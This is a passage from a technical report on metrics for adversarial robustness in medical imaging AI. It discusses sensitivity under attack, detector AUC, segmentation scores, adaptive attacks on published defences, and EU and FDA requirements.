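| Robust accuracy | 85% | 85% |
| Sensitivity | 30% | 80% |
| Specificity | 91% | 86% |
| Missed diseases | 70 | 20 |
| False alarms | 80 | 130 |

Both defences make 150 errors, so B is better if a missed disease does more harm than a false alarm. A third defence with 80 missed diseases and 30 false alarms would have a robust accuracy of 89%, but B would still be better if a missed disease did more than about 1.7 times as much harm as a false alarm. Sensitivity alone would be as misleading as robust accuracy, because a model that always reports disease has a sensitivity of 100% under any attack.

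Such lopsided errors also occur without any attack on the image's pixels. *AI in Dermato-Oncology* tested three general-purpose models that accept images and text on 52 skin lesions, half of them melanomas. Their accuracies were between 58% and 62%, but one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, correctly classified all 26 harmless lesions and missed 22 of the 26 melanomas.

In the mammography study, the attack was much better at hiding cancer than at faking it. It made the model misclassify 42 of the 44 positive images it had originally classified correctly (95.5%) and 209 of the 319 such negative images (65.5%). The overall rate of 69.1% is close to the rate for negatives because there were far more of them. If the attack corrected none of the model's original errors, sensitivity fell from 59.5% to 2.7% and specificity from 87.6% to 30.2%.

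An attacker who wants to hide cancers would alter only the positive scans, so the relevant metrics are sensitivity under attack and specificity on unaltered scans. Someone committing insurance fraud might instead make healthy patients appear ill. Papers that report both sensitivity and specificity, with and without an attack, let readers assess either threat.

### Clinical safety in a malaria test

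Hasan, Alghamdi and Nayeem (2026), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*, studied a model for finding malaria parasites with a mobile microscope. They compressed a vision transformer called Swin-Tiny by storing many of its weights as 8-bit integers, which made it about four times smaller. The dataset had 27,558 images of single red blood cells, half of them parasitised. Accuracy on unattacked images was about 98%.

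The compressed model kept 68% accuracy under FGSM but fell to 0.00% under PGD with 20 steps. Hasan and colleagues point out that random guessing between two classes would score about 50%. A score of zero means the model classified every parasitised cell as uninfected and every uninfected cell as parasitised, so sensitivity and specificity were both zero.

An intermediate score is much less informative. Under a transfer attack from a smaller network, the compressed model kept 81% accuracy. With equal numbers of the two kinds of cell, its sensitivity could be between 62% and 100%, and the paper doesn't break the score down by cell type. The published procedure also skips images that the model misread before the attack. If the 81% was calculated this way, accuracy over all images would be about 79%.

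The paper's evidence for "clinical safety" concerns compression, not attacks. Hasan and colleagues tested whether the model could recognise that 3,500 images of white blood cells were unlike the red cells it had trained on. With a threshold that accepted 95% of the malaria images, the model also accepted about 52% of the white blood cell images, both before and after compression. It is hard to call the model safe when it accepts about half of the images it should reject.

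They also compared the errors of the compressed and uncompressed models with McNemar's test, which uses only the images on which exactly one of the two is right. They describe the result, $p = 0.09$, as proof that the models are equivalent, but a result above 0.05 means only that the test did not find a clear difference. To show equivalence, they would have to state how large a difference would matter to patients and rule out one of that size.

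The scores also apply to single cells, but a doctor diagnoses a patient from many cells in a blood smear. In most malaria patients, only a small share of red cells carry parasites. An attack that reversed every answer would make nearly all the cells in any smear appear infected, which should alarm whoever read the report. An attacker who wanted to hide an infection would alter only the images of infected cells. Overall accuracy would then stay high even though sensitivity fell to zero.

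Hasan and colleagues warn that defending the model could also lead to deaths. In their hypothetical example, a defence lowers clean accuracy from 98% to 92%, and patients die of infections that the undefended model would have found. Whether that happens depends on the kind of error the defence adds. On a test set with equal numbers of infected and uninfected cells, the six-point loss could consist entirely of missed infections, which would lower sensitivity by 12 points, or entirely of false alarms, which would leave sensitivity unchanged.

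## Scores for detectors and for segmentation models

The defences compared so far give every scan a diagnosis. A detector can instead reject a suspicious scan and leave it to a radiologist, so a tester has to count rejections as well as right and wrong answers. Models that outline a lesion need their own scores, because an outline can be partly right.

### Detection AUC and the true-positive rate

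A detector gives each image a suspicion score. Detection AUC is the chance that a random attacked image gets a higher score than a random unaltered one.

To use a detector, a hospital must choose a threshold score above which it rejects a scan. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of attacked images that score above the threshold, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of unaltered images that do. Testers often fix the FPR, at 1% for example, and report the resulting TPR.

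AUC covers every threshold, including those that no hospital would use. Suppose detector A's scores follow two bell curves, one for attacked and one for unaltered images, with means two standard deviations apart. Detector B gives 84% of attacked images a higher score than any unaltered image, but its scores for the other 16% follow the same distribution as those for unaltered images. Both detectors have an AUC of 0.92.

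| False-positive rate | TPR, detector A | TPR, detector B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 84% |
| 5% | 64% | 85% |
| 50% | 98% | 92% |

A hospital that can tolerate few false alarms should clearly prefer B.

Neither metric can be compared directly with robust accuracy, because neither depends on whether the model's diagnosis is correct. If a detector misses an attacked scan that the model still classifies correctly, the miss does not harm the patient. Robust models often classify attacked images correctly. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021) notes that adversarially trained models do so for more than half of adversarial inputs on CIFAR-10, and argues that a defence should reject the images that the model would misclassify, attacked or not.

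### Counting rejections and wrong diagnoses together

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a definition that covers both kinds of defence. An image counts as an error if the defence misreads or rejects the unaltered version, or if it accepts and misreads any altered version within the budget:

$$R_{\text{det}}(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i) \neq y_i \ \text{ or } \ f(x_i+\delta) \notin \{y_i, \text{reject}\} \ \text{ for some } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon\big]$$

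For a model that never rejects anything, this is the ordinary robust error.

The next table applies the idea to three imaginary defences, each tested on the unaltered and attacked versions of 1,000 scans. The robust classifier has 80% clean accuracy and 55% robust accuracy. The fragile classifier has 92% clean accuracy and misclassifies every attacked scan, but its detector catches 95% of attacked scans and wrongly rejects 10% of unaltered ones.

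| Defence | Unaltered, accepted but misread | Unaltered, rejected | Attacked, accepted and misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust classifier, no detector | 200 | 0 | 450 |
| Fragile classifier with detector | 72 | 100 | 50 |
| Detector that rejects everything | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |

A detector that rejects every scan is like the constant classifier. It has a true-positive rate of 100% and never causes a misdiagnosis, but its error is 100% under Tramèr's definition. The robust classifier's error is 45%, and the fragile classifier's is at most 22.2%. The separate columns are still worth reporting, because a misread scan can harm the patient, while a rejected one takes up a radiologist's time.

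Many papers give only the detector's rates. Tramèr then uses the bound

$$R_{\text{det}} \le \text{FPR} + \text{FNR} + R_{\text{nat}}$$

where FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of attacked images that the detector misses. For the fragile classifier, this gives 10% + 5% + 8% = 23%, slightly too high because it counts eight scans twice, once as misread and once as rejected. Tramèr could not derive a useful bound for papers that report a single AUC. Detectors A and B show why: at the best threshold, FPR and FNR add up to 32% for A and 16% for B, although their AUCs are equal.

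Even with the same definition of error, a detector has an easier task than a classifier at the same budget. Tramèr proves that anyone with a robust detector could, in principle, build a classifier that is equally robust at half the budget:

1. An attacker alters a scan by at most $\epsilon/2$.
2. If the detector accepts the altered scan, the new classifier uses the diagnosis that comes with it.
3. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches all images within $\epsilon/2$ of the altered scan for one that the detector accepts. The original scan is among them, so the search always finds something.
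4. Whatever it finds lies within $\epsilon$ of the original scan. A detector that is robust at $\epsilon$ gives any accepted image in that range the correct diagnosis.

The search would take far too long to be practical, but the proof can still be used to check whether a detector's reported robustness is plausible. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors for everyday images and found that the results reported for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any then known. One detector was reported to reach 75% accuracy at an $L_2$ budget of 2.9, counting rejected attacks as successes for the defence. The best classifier at half that budget reached 30%. He thinks it more likely that the claims are mistaken than that a dozen breakthroughs went unnoticed, because most of the detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks that did not try to evade them.

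Tramèr accepts that unlimited searching might make robust classification much easier, but he knows of no way to gain robustness from extra computation alone. Among certified defences, whose claims rest on proofs, he cites nearly equal results for the best detector (37% at 8/255) and the best classifier (39% at 4/255). The fair comparison for a detector's result at 8/255 is therefore a classifier's result at about 4/255.

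### Two tests on medical images

Detectors have achieved very high scores on medical images. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, attacked two-class models for retinal photographs, chest X-rays and skin lesions. They used FGSM, BIM, PGD and the Carlini and Wagner (CW) attack, and altered only images that the models had classified correctly. They then trained four detectors on signals from inside each network.

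| Detector | What it uses | Lowest AUC | Highest AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | Closeness to training images of the same class | 0.993 | 1.000 |
| Deep features | Activations near the network's output | 0.987 | 1.000 |
| Quantised deep features | The same activations in coarser steps | 0.865 | 1.000 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Distances to the nearest neighbours | 0.648 | 0.996 |

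Every detector had its lowest score under FGSM, the weakest of the four attacks. Some of the images the detectors missed may have been harmless, because the skin model still classified 30% of images correctly under FGSM at 1/255.

Ma and colleagues conclude that attacks on medical images are much easier to detect than attacks on everyday ones. They also report that detectors trained on one attack recognised the other three with a perfect AUC of 1.000 in every case. This result is weaker evidence than it appears, because they trained and tested the detectors on attacked versions of the same images, so a detector could have learned to recognise particular images. On new skin images, a detector trained and tested on FGSM scored lower, at 0.987.

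A high detection AUC does not mean that the model diagnoses well. Without an attack, the chest X-ray model had 94% accuracy but a diagnostic AUC of only 0.61, so one class probably dominated the test set. The kernel density detector was almost perfect on the same images, but a hospital using both would still have received poor diagnoses on unaltered scans.

The 14 detectors Tramèr examined include the original versions of the kernel density and local intrinsic dimensionality detectors. If the results claimed for these two were correct, they would imply classifiers more robust than the best known at the time. Both detectors therefore need to be tested against an adaptive attack before anyone relies on their scores on medical images.

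*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) proposes a simpler detector that needs no training. It adds weak random noise to a scan and rejects the scan if the model's output changes by more than a threshold. The noise barely affects the diagnosis of an unaltered scan but often undoes an attack. The paper tests the detector on chest X-rays, brain MRI and retinal photographs, with three networks and four attacks: FGSM, BIM, PGD and DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters the model's answer.

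On average, the detector caught 94.8% of attacked images and wrongly rejected 3.0% of unaltered ones. Its true-positive rate ranged from 81.7%, for FGSM on retinal photographs, to 99.8%, for DeepFool on brain MRI. The 99.8% figure is labelled as accuracy in the abstract but is a true-positive rate in the results.

These averages leave out images that the model misread before the attack and attacks that failed to change the answer. For one network on chest X-rays, the average true-positive rate was 99.1%, but it fell to 86.1% when Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska included all 624 test images. Most of that fall came from 67 images on which the model's original output was closer to the wrong diagnosis. The detector flagged only about 15 of them, probably because they needed little or no alteration to count as attacked. Failing to flag an unsuccessful attack does no harm, but misreading a scan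 does, whether or not anyone altered it. The true-positive rate counts both cases as misses, while the combined count separates them.

Stopping each iterative attack as soon as the model's answer changed may also have helped the detector, because it left the image just past the decision boundary, where a little noise can push it back. An attacker could continue until the wrong answer was more stable. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska claim that nobody can craft an adaptive attack against their method, but they did not test one, and attackers can average gradients over random noise.

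### When attacks are rare

Even with a false-positive rate of 3%, most alarms will be false if few scans are attacked. The table applies the 2026 detector's average rates to 100,000 scans.

| Share of scans attacked | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9,480 | 2,700 | 78% |
| 1 in 100 | 948 | 2,970 | 24% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95 | 2,997 | 3% |
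| 1 in 10,000 | 9 | 3,000 | 0.3% |

If $p$ is the share of scans attacked, the last column is

$$\frac{p \cdot \text{TPR}}{p \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-p)\cdot\text{FPR}}$$

AUC, TPR and FPR do not depend on $p$, which makes them convenient for comparing detectors, but a hospital can't tell from them how often an alarm will be right.

If one scan in 1,000 were attacked, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.095% for half of the alarms to be real. Showing that a detector is that good would take roughly 3,200 unaltered scans with no false alarms, several times the size of the whole chest X-ray test set. High detection scores on a few hundred images therefore leave the false-positive rate, the most important number, uncertain.

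How much the false alarms matter depends on how the hospital responds to alarms. If a rejected scan only goes to a radiologist, 3% of scans need an extra reading. If every alarm starts a security investigation, staff would investigate about 32 false alarms for each real one and might soon start ignoring all alarms.

### Dice and IoU

A segmentation model decides for each pixel whether it belongs to a structure such as a lesion. If $P$ is the set of pixels that the model marks and $G$ is the set that an expert marked, the two usual scores are

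$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2|P \cap G|}{|P| + |G|}, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{|P \cap G|}{|P \cup G|}$$

Dice and IoU (intersection over union) both run from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect outline. If a lesion has 1,000 pixels and the model marks 800, of which 600 are correct, Dice is 1,200/1,800, or 0.67, and IoU is 600/1,200, or 0.50.

For a single outline, either score determines the other:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,\text{IoU}}{1+\text{IoU}}$$

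The two scores therefore always rank outlines of one lesion in the same order, but their averages over many images can disagree.

A model that gives every pixel the same label will find it harder to score well on Dice and IoU than on pixel accuracy, the share of pixels labelled correctly. If a lesion fills 5% of the image, a model that marks nothing has a pixel accuracy of 95% but a Dice and IoU of 0. A model that marks the entire image can still score fairly well if the lesion is large. It gets a Dice of 0.40 and an IoU of 0.25 when the lesion fills a quarter of the image.

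### The strongest attack depends on the score

An attack on a segmentation model changes the image's pixels to increase a chosen loss. Dong and colleagues ran PGD against U-Net, a widely used segmentation network, with three losses. One was cross-entropy, which penalises each wrongly labelled pixel, and the other two were based directly on IoU and Dice. The table gives their results for skin lesions at 8/255.

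| Loss used by the attack | IoU, undefended | Dice, undefended | IoU, adversarially trained | Dice, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.818 | 0.883 | 0.803 | 0.867 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.167 | 0.255 | 0.601 | 0.700 |
| IoU | 0.073 | 0.193 | 0.573 | 0.698 |
| Dice | 0.082 | 0.140 | 0.594 | 0.694 |

IoU and Dice each fall most when the attack targets that score. This is also true of models that outline the lungs on chest X-rays, and of the defended model, where the differences are much smaller.

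Attacking with cross-entropy and reporting Dice would therefore overstate the undefended model's robustness, giving a score of 0.255 instead of 0.140. It would also understate the benefit of adversarial training, which raises Dice by 0.445 under the cross-entropy attack but by 0.554 under the Dice attack. As with robust accuracy, the lowest score under any attack is the best estimate of the worst case.

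The cross-entropy attack becomes the stronger of the two when the attacker doesn't have the model. Dong and colleagues also computed perturbations on SegNet, another segmentation network, and tested them on the undefended U-Net. On skin lesions at 8/255, the Dice score fell to 0.780 with the cross-entropy attack and 0.804 with the Dice attack. The gap was wider on lungs, where the scores were 0.856 and 0.931 respectively.

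An average IoU of 0.073 allows an average Dice of at most 0.136 if both scores cover the same outlines, but the published table gives 0.193. Dong and colleagues average IoU over all classes, presumably lesion and background, and may have calculated Dice for the lesion alone. This could also explain why the two attacks differ. For a single outline, any change that lowers IoU also lowers Dice, and PGD uses only the direction in which each pixel should change, so both losses should produce the same attack. The difference probably comes from how the program calculated each loss, so another program might not reproduce it.

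### Recovery rate in a thyroid study

Researchers often score segmentation defences by how much of the lost overlap they restore. In *Adversarial robustness of deep learning-based thyroid nodule segmentation in ultrasound*, Nicholas Dietrich and David McShannon trained a U-Net to outline thyroid nodules. They tested it on one image from each of 31 nodules that they had kept out of training. Without an attack, the average Dice score was 0.76.

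Their attacks received only outlines from the model and were limited to 500 queries per image. One added noise resembling ordinary ultrasound speckle near the edge of the nodule and lowered Dice to 0.47. The other disturbed the image's texture at intermediate spatial frequencies and lowered Dice to 0.65. The speckle attack changed some pixels by about a quarter of the full range, so its results are not comparable with tests that limit changes to 8/255. Both attacks also guided their search with the expert's outline, which a real attacker would probably not have.

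Three defences altered the image before it was fed to the model. Randomised preprocessing averaged the model's predictions over five randomly rescaled and blurred copies. Denoising applied a fixed blur and filter. The ensemble combined the predictions for five randomly altered copies and gave more weight to pixels where they agreed. None of the attacks was designed to account for these defences.

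For each image, recovery rate divides the Dice that the defence restores by the Dice that the attack removed:

$$r_i = \frac{D_i^{\text{defended}} - D_i^{\text{attacked}}}{D_i^{\text{clean}} - D_i^{\text{attacked}}}$$

Dietrich and McShannon then average this over the 31 images.

| Defence | Dice gain, speckle | Recovery, speckle | Dice gain, frequency | Recovery, frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
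| Randomised preprocessing | 0.09 | 29.3% | 0.016 | 16.9% |
| Denoising | 0.10 | 35.6% | 0.015 | 20.6% |
| Ensemble | 0.08 | 28.2% | 0.009 | 8.1% |

All three gains against the speckle attack were statistically significant with only 31 images, because the paired test compared each image's Dice with and without the defence. Dice varied widely between nodules, so comparing separate groups of images would have given a margin of error of about ±0.12 for denoising, larger than the gain. The paired comparison gives a 95% interval of 0.06 to 0.15 for the gain from denoising.

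None of the gains against the frequency attack was significant. Dietrich and McShannon concluded in their preprint that the defences did not mitigate this attack, but they called the result inconclusive in the published version. With 31 images, the test had less than a 5% chance of detecting effects as small as those observed. It would need more than 500 images to have a reasonable chance of detecting the largest of them.

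The recovery rates for the frequency attack are also unreliable. Denoising has a higher recovery rate than randomised preprocessing but a slightly smaller average gain. Dividing denoising's average gain by the average loss gives 0.015/0.11, or about 14%, but the reported rate is 20.6%. For the speckle attack, the same calculation gives 34%, close to the reported 35.6%.

The two methods diverge when the attack barely affects some images, because the recovery rate for those images divides by a number close to zero. Suppose an attack lowers Dice by 0.40 on one image and by 0.01 on another, and a defence raises it by 0.10 and 0.03. The recovery rates are 25% and 300%, which average 162%, although the defence restored only 0.13 of the 0.41 lost in total, or 32%. If the defence had instead lowered Dice by 0.03 on the second image, the average would be −138%. If the attack had no effect on an image,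 its recovery rate would be undefined.

Dietrich and McShannon also tried SimBA, a general-purpose attack that changes one pixel at a time, and it lowered average Dice by only 0.01. Denoising changes the average Dice of unattacked images by 0.003. A shift of that size would count as 31% of the drop caused by SimBA, even if it had nothing to do with the attack.

The averaging can even reverse the sign of the recovery rate. Precision is the share of marked pixels that belong to the nodule. The speckle attack lowered average precision from 0.81 to 0.58, and each defence raised it to between 0.60 and 0.62. Yet the lowest of the three reported recovery rates for precision was −4.6%, as if that defence had lowered precision further.

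Recovery rate can also include an effect that the defence has on unattacked images. Under the frequency attack, denoising raised recall, the share of the nodule that the model marks, from 0.68 to 0.75. The reported recovery rate was 87.7%. But denoising also raised recall on unattacked images, from 0.76 to 0.81, and lowered precision by the same amount. Much of the apparent recovery may therefore come from the model drawing larger outlines on blurred images.

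All three defences compare differently when scored by the distance between outlines. The 95th percentile Hausdorff distance is roughly how far apart the model's and the expert's boundaries are after ignoring the worst 5% of points. Under the speckle attack, it averaged 47.6 pixels without a defence and between 48.3 and 49.6 pixels with one. Denoising had the best Dice score but the largest average distance. The distances vary so much between images that these differences could be chance, but there is no sign that the defences brought the boundaries closer together.

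## Proposals for a common way of reporting

Dietrich and McShannon published both scores for the thyroid defences, which is how readers can tell that one improved and the other did not. Many studies publish too little for such a check. Some researchers want one standard test for every defence, while others want metrics that suit each medical task. A third group argues that hospitals should protect the images instead of relying on robust models.

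### One number on a fixed test

The simplest proposal is to test every defence with the same images, attack and perturbation budget, and rank the defences by robust accuracy. RobustBench does this for everyday photographs, and Dong and colleagues adopted its settings for medical images, with AutoAttack and budgets up to 8/255. The main advantage is that researchers can't choose a test that favours their own defence.

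AutoAttack is a stronger test than PGD. On the four-class retinal task, for example, ResNet-18 with the HAT defence scored 11.3% under PGD at 8/255 but 1.7% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack takes longer but is still practical to run. Dong and colleagues needed about 12 minutes for the retinal photographs and 24 minutes for the skin images, compared with 23 and 40 seconds for PGD.

The main objection is that the best model at one budget may be the wrong one to use. Dong and colleagues trained networks to recognise 14 chest diseases, using standard adversarial training with two budgets. The table gives the networks' AUC under PGD.

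| Training | No attack | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.710 | 0.233 | 0.140 | 0.117 |
| Adversarial, 4/255 | 0.736 | 0.659 | 0.517 | 0.304 |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 0.714 | 0.671 | 0.531 | 0.355 |

At an attack budget of 8/255, both defended networks have an AUC well below 0.5, so neither gives a usable diagnosis, even though the network trained at 8/255 would rank higher. The network trained at 4/255 is better on unaltered X-rays and almost as good under weak attacks, so it is the more sensible choice for a hospital that expects few attacks.

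A ranking also doesn't show whether the top method is good enough to use. In another test, Dong and colleagues compared three ways of training a model that matches chest X-rays with written reports. One of them, FARE, had the highest AUC on all three image collections, both with and without an attack. A standard test is meant to identify methods that consistently rank first, but FARE's AUC under attack on one collection, PadChest, was 0.505, barely better than guessing.

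Finally, robust accuracy counts a missed disease the same as a false alarm, and no other fixed weighting would suit every disease.

### Metrics chosen for the task

Ghamizi and colleagues recommend choosing the metric to fit the task and the threat model. A model that assigns one diagnosis needs a different metric from one that finds several diseases or grades their severity. Testers should also state how the attacker's training data relate to the hospital's, and identify which errors are dangerous. For example, confusing two diseases does more harm when they need different treatments.

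This approach can also account for uncertain labels. The CheXpert chest X-ray dataset labels some findings as uncertain instead of present or absent. If the correct diagnosis is in doubt, a changed answer isn't necessarily an error, but ordinary robust accuracy can't reflect this.

*Metrics Reloaded* (2024), by Lena Maier-Hein, Annika Reinke and colleagues, gives a general procedure for choosing metrics in medical imaging. Researchers first describe their problem in a "problem fingerprint", noting, for instance, whether one class is rare and whether some errors are more serious than others. They then use a decision guide to choose suitable metrics. For classifying whole images, these can include a score over all classes, a score for each class and a score that needs no threshold, such as AUC. The guidance covers validation in general, so anyone testing a defence would have to add a threat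 model and calculate each metric with and without an attack.

Curl and colleagues plan to combine attack success rate (ASR), image quality and perturbation size in a composite metric. Composite scores would be easy to compare but hard to interpret. If the metric were ASR multiplied by structural similarity (SSIM), an attack with 90% success and an SSIM of 0.60 would score 0.54, the same as one with 60% success and an SSIM of 0.90. The first attack succeeds more often, but the second is probably harder to notice.

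The strongest objection to choosing metrics for each task is that authors can pick the ones that favour their defence. Suppose a new defence is no better than an old one, and chance decides which scores higher on each of five independent metrics. The new defence will score higher on at least one metric 97% of the time. Real metrics are correlated, so the true figure would be lower, but in one test by Ghamizi and colleagues, four of the six models led on at least one of five metrics.

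Authors can reduce this problem by publishing their main metric, attack and budget before they run the test. They can still add metrics later, but readers will know which ones they chose after seeing the results. However, publishing a plan doesn't make a poor metric suitable, and two teams with different plans may still report scores that aren't comparable.

### Protecting the image instead

Levy and colleagues argue that hospitals should focus on preventing anyone from altering scans. Part of their case rests on their adaptive attacks against five published medical defences, which they rebuilt and attacked within the budgets that the original authors had used. These are some of their results, as percentages where higher is better:

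| Defence | Images | No attack | Original attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector (MGM) | Chest X-rays | 95.2 | 90.4 | 4.0 |
| Several networks combined | Lung CT | 84.7 | 80.4 | 0.0 |
| Built-in denoiser | Chest X-rays | 85.5 | 43.2 | 3.0 |
| Added network layers (RBF) | Chest X-rays | 84.6 | 50.0 | 22.9 |
| Adversarial training with a detector (GMM) | Retinal cross-sections | 99.0 | 52.1 | 14.1 |

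Levy and colleagues used different networks from those in the original papers for two of the five tests, because the original networks performed poorly on their data. The drops are still large enough to cast serious doubt on scores from attacks that ignore the defence.

The other part of their case is that hospitals control a scan from the moment a machine produces it. They can encrypt their networks, update their software and add a digital signature to each scan, which works as follows:

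1. The scanner calculates a hash, a short code that would almost certainly change if any pixel changed.
2. It encrypts the hash with a private key that no other device has. The result is the signature.
3. Before the model reads the scan, a program decrypts the signature with a public key and compares it with a new hash of the image.
4. If the two codes differ, the file has changed since the scanner signed it.

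Signatures detect changes of any size and don't lower the model's clean accuracy. DICOM, the usual file format for medical scans, already has a field for them, although Levy and colleagues note that only some scanners can create them.

But a signature doesn't help if the attacker controls the scanner or has its private key. It also can't protect a skin photograph that someone alters before sending it to the hospital. Ordinary resizing or compression changes the hash, so a program that does either would have to check the old signature and add a new one. Hospital networks are also less closed than the argument requires. Levy and colleagues themselves cite a report that a billion medical images were exposed online in 2020.

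Securing images would reduce the need for robustness but not remove it. If attackers would otherwise alter 20% of a hospital's scans and signatures stopped 95% of those attacks, only 1% of scans would reach the model altered. In the two-class retinal benchmark, no defence of ResNet-18 made up for its loss of clean accuracy until attackers altered about 17% of scans. A hospital that relies on signatures should know what share of its scans it verifies before the model processes them, because robustness still matters for the rest.

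### What a report must contain

Researchers don't have to agree on one metric if they publish enough data for readers to calculate the others. For a classifier, the most useful record is a file with one row per test image, giving the correct label, the model's answer for the unaltered image and its answer after each attack. Readers also need:

- the number of test images and the share in each class;
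- the budget, including how the tester measured distance and scaled the pixels;
- the attack's settings, such as its loss, number of steps, step size and restarts;
- what the attacker knew, which surrogate a transfer attack used, and whether the attack was adaptive;
- which images the tester attacked, and how many random draws the attack averaged over if the defence is random.

If privacy rules prevent authors from publishing a row for each patient, they can publish four counts for each class instead. Suppose a test set has 300 diseased and 700 healthy patients:

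| Model's answers | Diseased | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Right before and after the attack | 120 | 560 |
| Right before, wrong after | 120 | 70 |
| Wrong before, right after | 6 | 14 |
| Wrong before and after | 54 | 56 |

These eight numbers are enough to calculate most of the classification metrics:

| Metric | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 870/1,000 | 87% |
| Accuracy under attack | 700/1,000 | 70% |
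| Right both before and after | 680/1,000 | 68% |
| ASR over all images | 300/1,000 | 30% |
| Conditional ASR | 190/870 | 22% |
| Fooling ratio | 210/1,000 | 21% |
| Sensitivity, before and after | 240/300 and 126/300 | 80% and 42% |
| Specificity, before and after | 630/700 and 574/700 | 90% and 82% |
| Balanced accuracy, before and after | Average of sensitivity and specificity | 85% and 62% |
| Constant classifier ("healthy") | 700/1,000 | 70% |

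The 68% figure is the better estimate of robust accuracy because it counts the 20 corrected errors as wrong. The table also shows that the model under attack is no more accurate than one that always answers "healthy". Among the patients the model first classified correctly, the attack succeeded on half of those with disease but only 11% of those who were healthy.

Readers could not have found any of this damage to sensitivity from the two accuracies and the class shares alone. An accuracy of 70% under attack would be compatible with any sensitivity from 0% to 100%. Conditional ASR could be anywhere from 20% to 34%, depending on how many errors the attack corrected.

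Separate rows for each image also let readers calculate the combined effect of several attacks. If a second attack also succeeds on 190 of the 870 images, the two attacks together could succeed on between 22% and 44% of them, depending on how many of their successes are on the same images. Readers can also make a paired comparison of two defences, which requires counting the images that only one defence classified correctly. With three or more classes, the rows also show when a model switches from one wrong answer to another, which readers need to know to calculate the fooling ratio.

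Some metrics require more data. AUC needs the model's score for each image before and after the attack, and top-k accuracy needs its probability for every disease. Evaluating a detector requires its suspicion score for each unaltered and attacked image, and certified accuracy requires the certified distance for each image. Distortion measures such as SSIM require the altered images or a value for each one. To plot accuracy against the budget, readers need the model's answers at several budgets.

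Other researchers need the model and the code for the defence so that they can run a stronger attack themselves, because none of these records can correct for a weak one.

### What regulators ask for

Neither the EU's AI Act nor the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) prescribes a metric for adversarial robustness. Article 15 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must state the level of accuracy and the relevant accuracy metrics in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, they must also take measures against adversarial examples. The article sets no minimum score and lets providers choose which metric to declare, such as accuracy or AUC.

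Annex IV of the Act also requires providers' technical documentation to include the metrics they used to measure robustness. This documentation is for regulators and assessment bodies, so doctors and researchers may never see it.

These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, and the new date for medical devices is 2 August 2028, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026) says that date covers devices that need an independent assessment under EU device law and either are AI systems or use one as a safety component. A system on the market by then will generally fall under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, although separate rules cover systems intended for public authorities.

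Article 15 may also apply only in part to medical devices. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where device law already gives equivalent protection, and it can limit the AI Act's requirements in those cases. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) describes a separate proposal to make device law the main framework for medical AI.

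Technical standards could still specify how to measure robustness. But the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports that the European standards bodies had published only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. The new application date doesn't depend on the standards, so the duties could begin before a standard for measuring robustness exists.

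The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), still a non-binding draft in July 2026, covers what manufacturers should submit when they apply to sell a device that uses AI in the United States. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA releases draft guidance on AI enabled medical devices* lists performance validation, risk management plans and clear labelling of the device's limitations among the recommendations. The draft includes model evasion, another name for attacks with adversarial examples, among the security threats to AI devices, but it sets no budget or score for testing against these attacks.

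The FDA finalised guidance in August 2025 on planned changes to AI devices. National Law Review's *FDA final guidance PCCP streamlining FDA approval AI enabled medical devices* explains that these devices may need repeated adjustments. Manufacturers can describe in advance how they will change a model and test the new version. They could use the same plan to commit to a robustness metric, an attack and a budget before they know how the new version will score.
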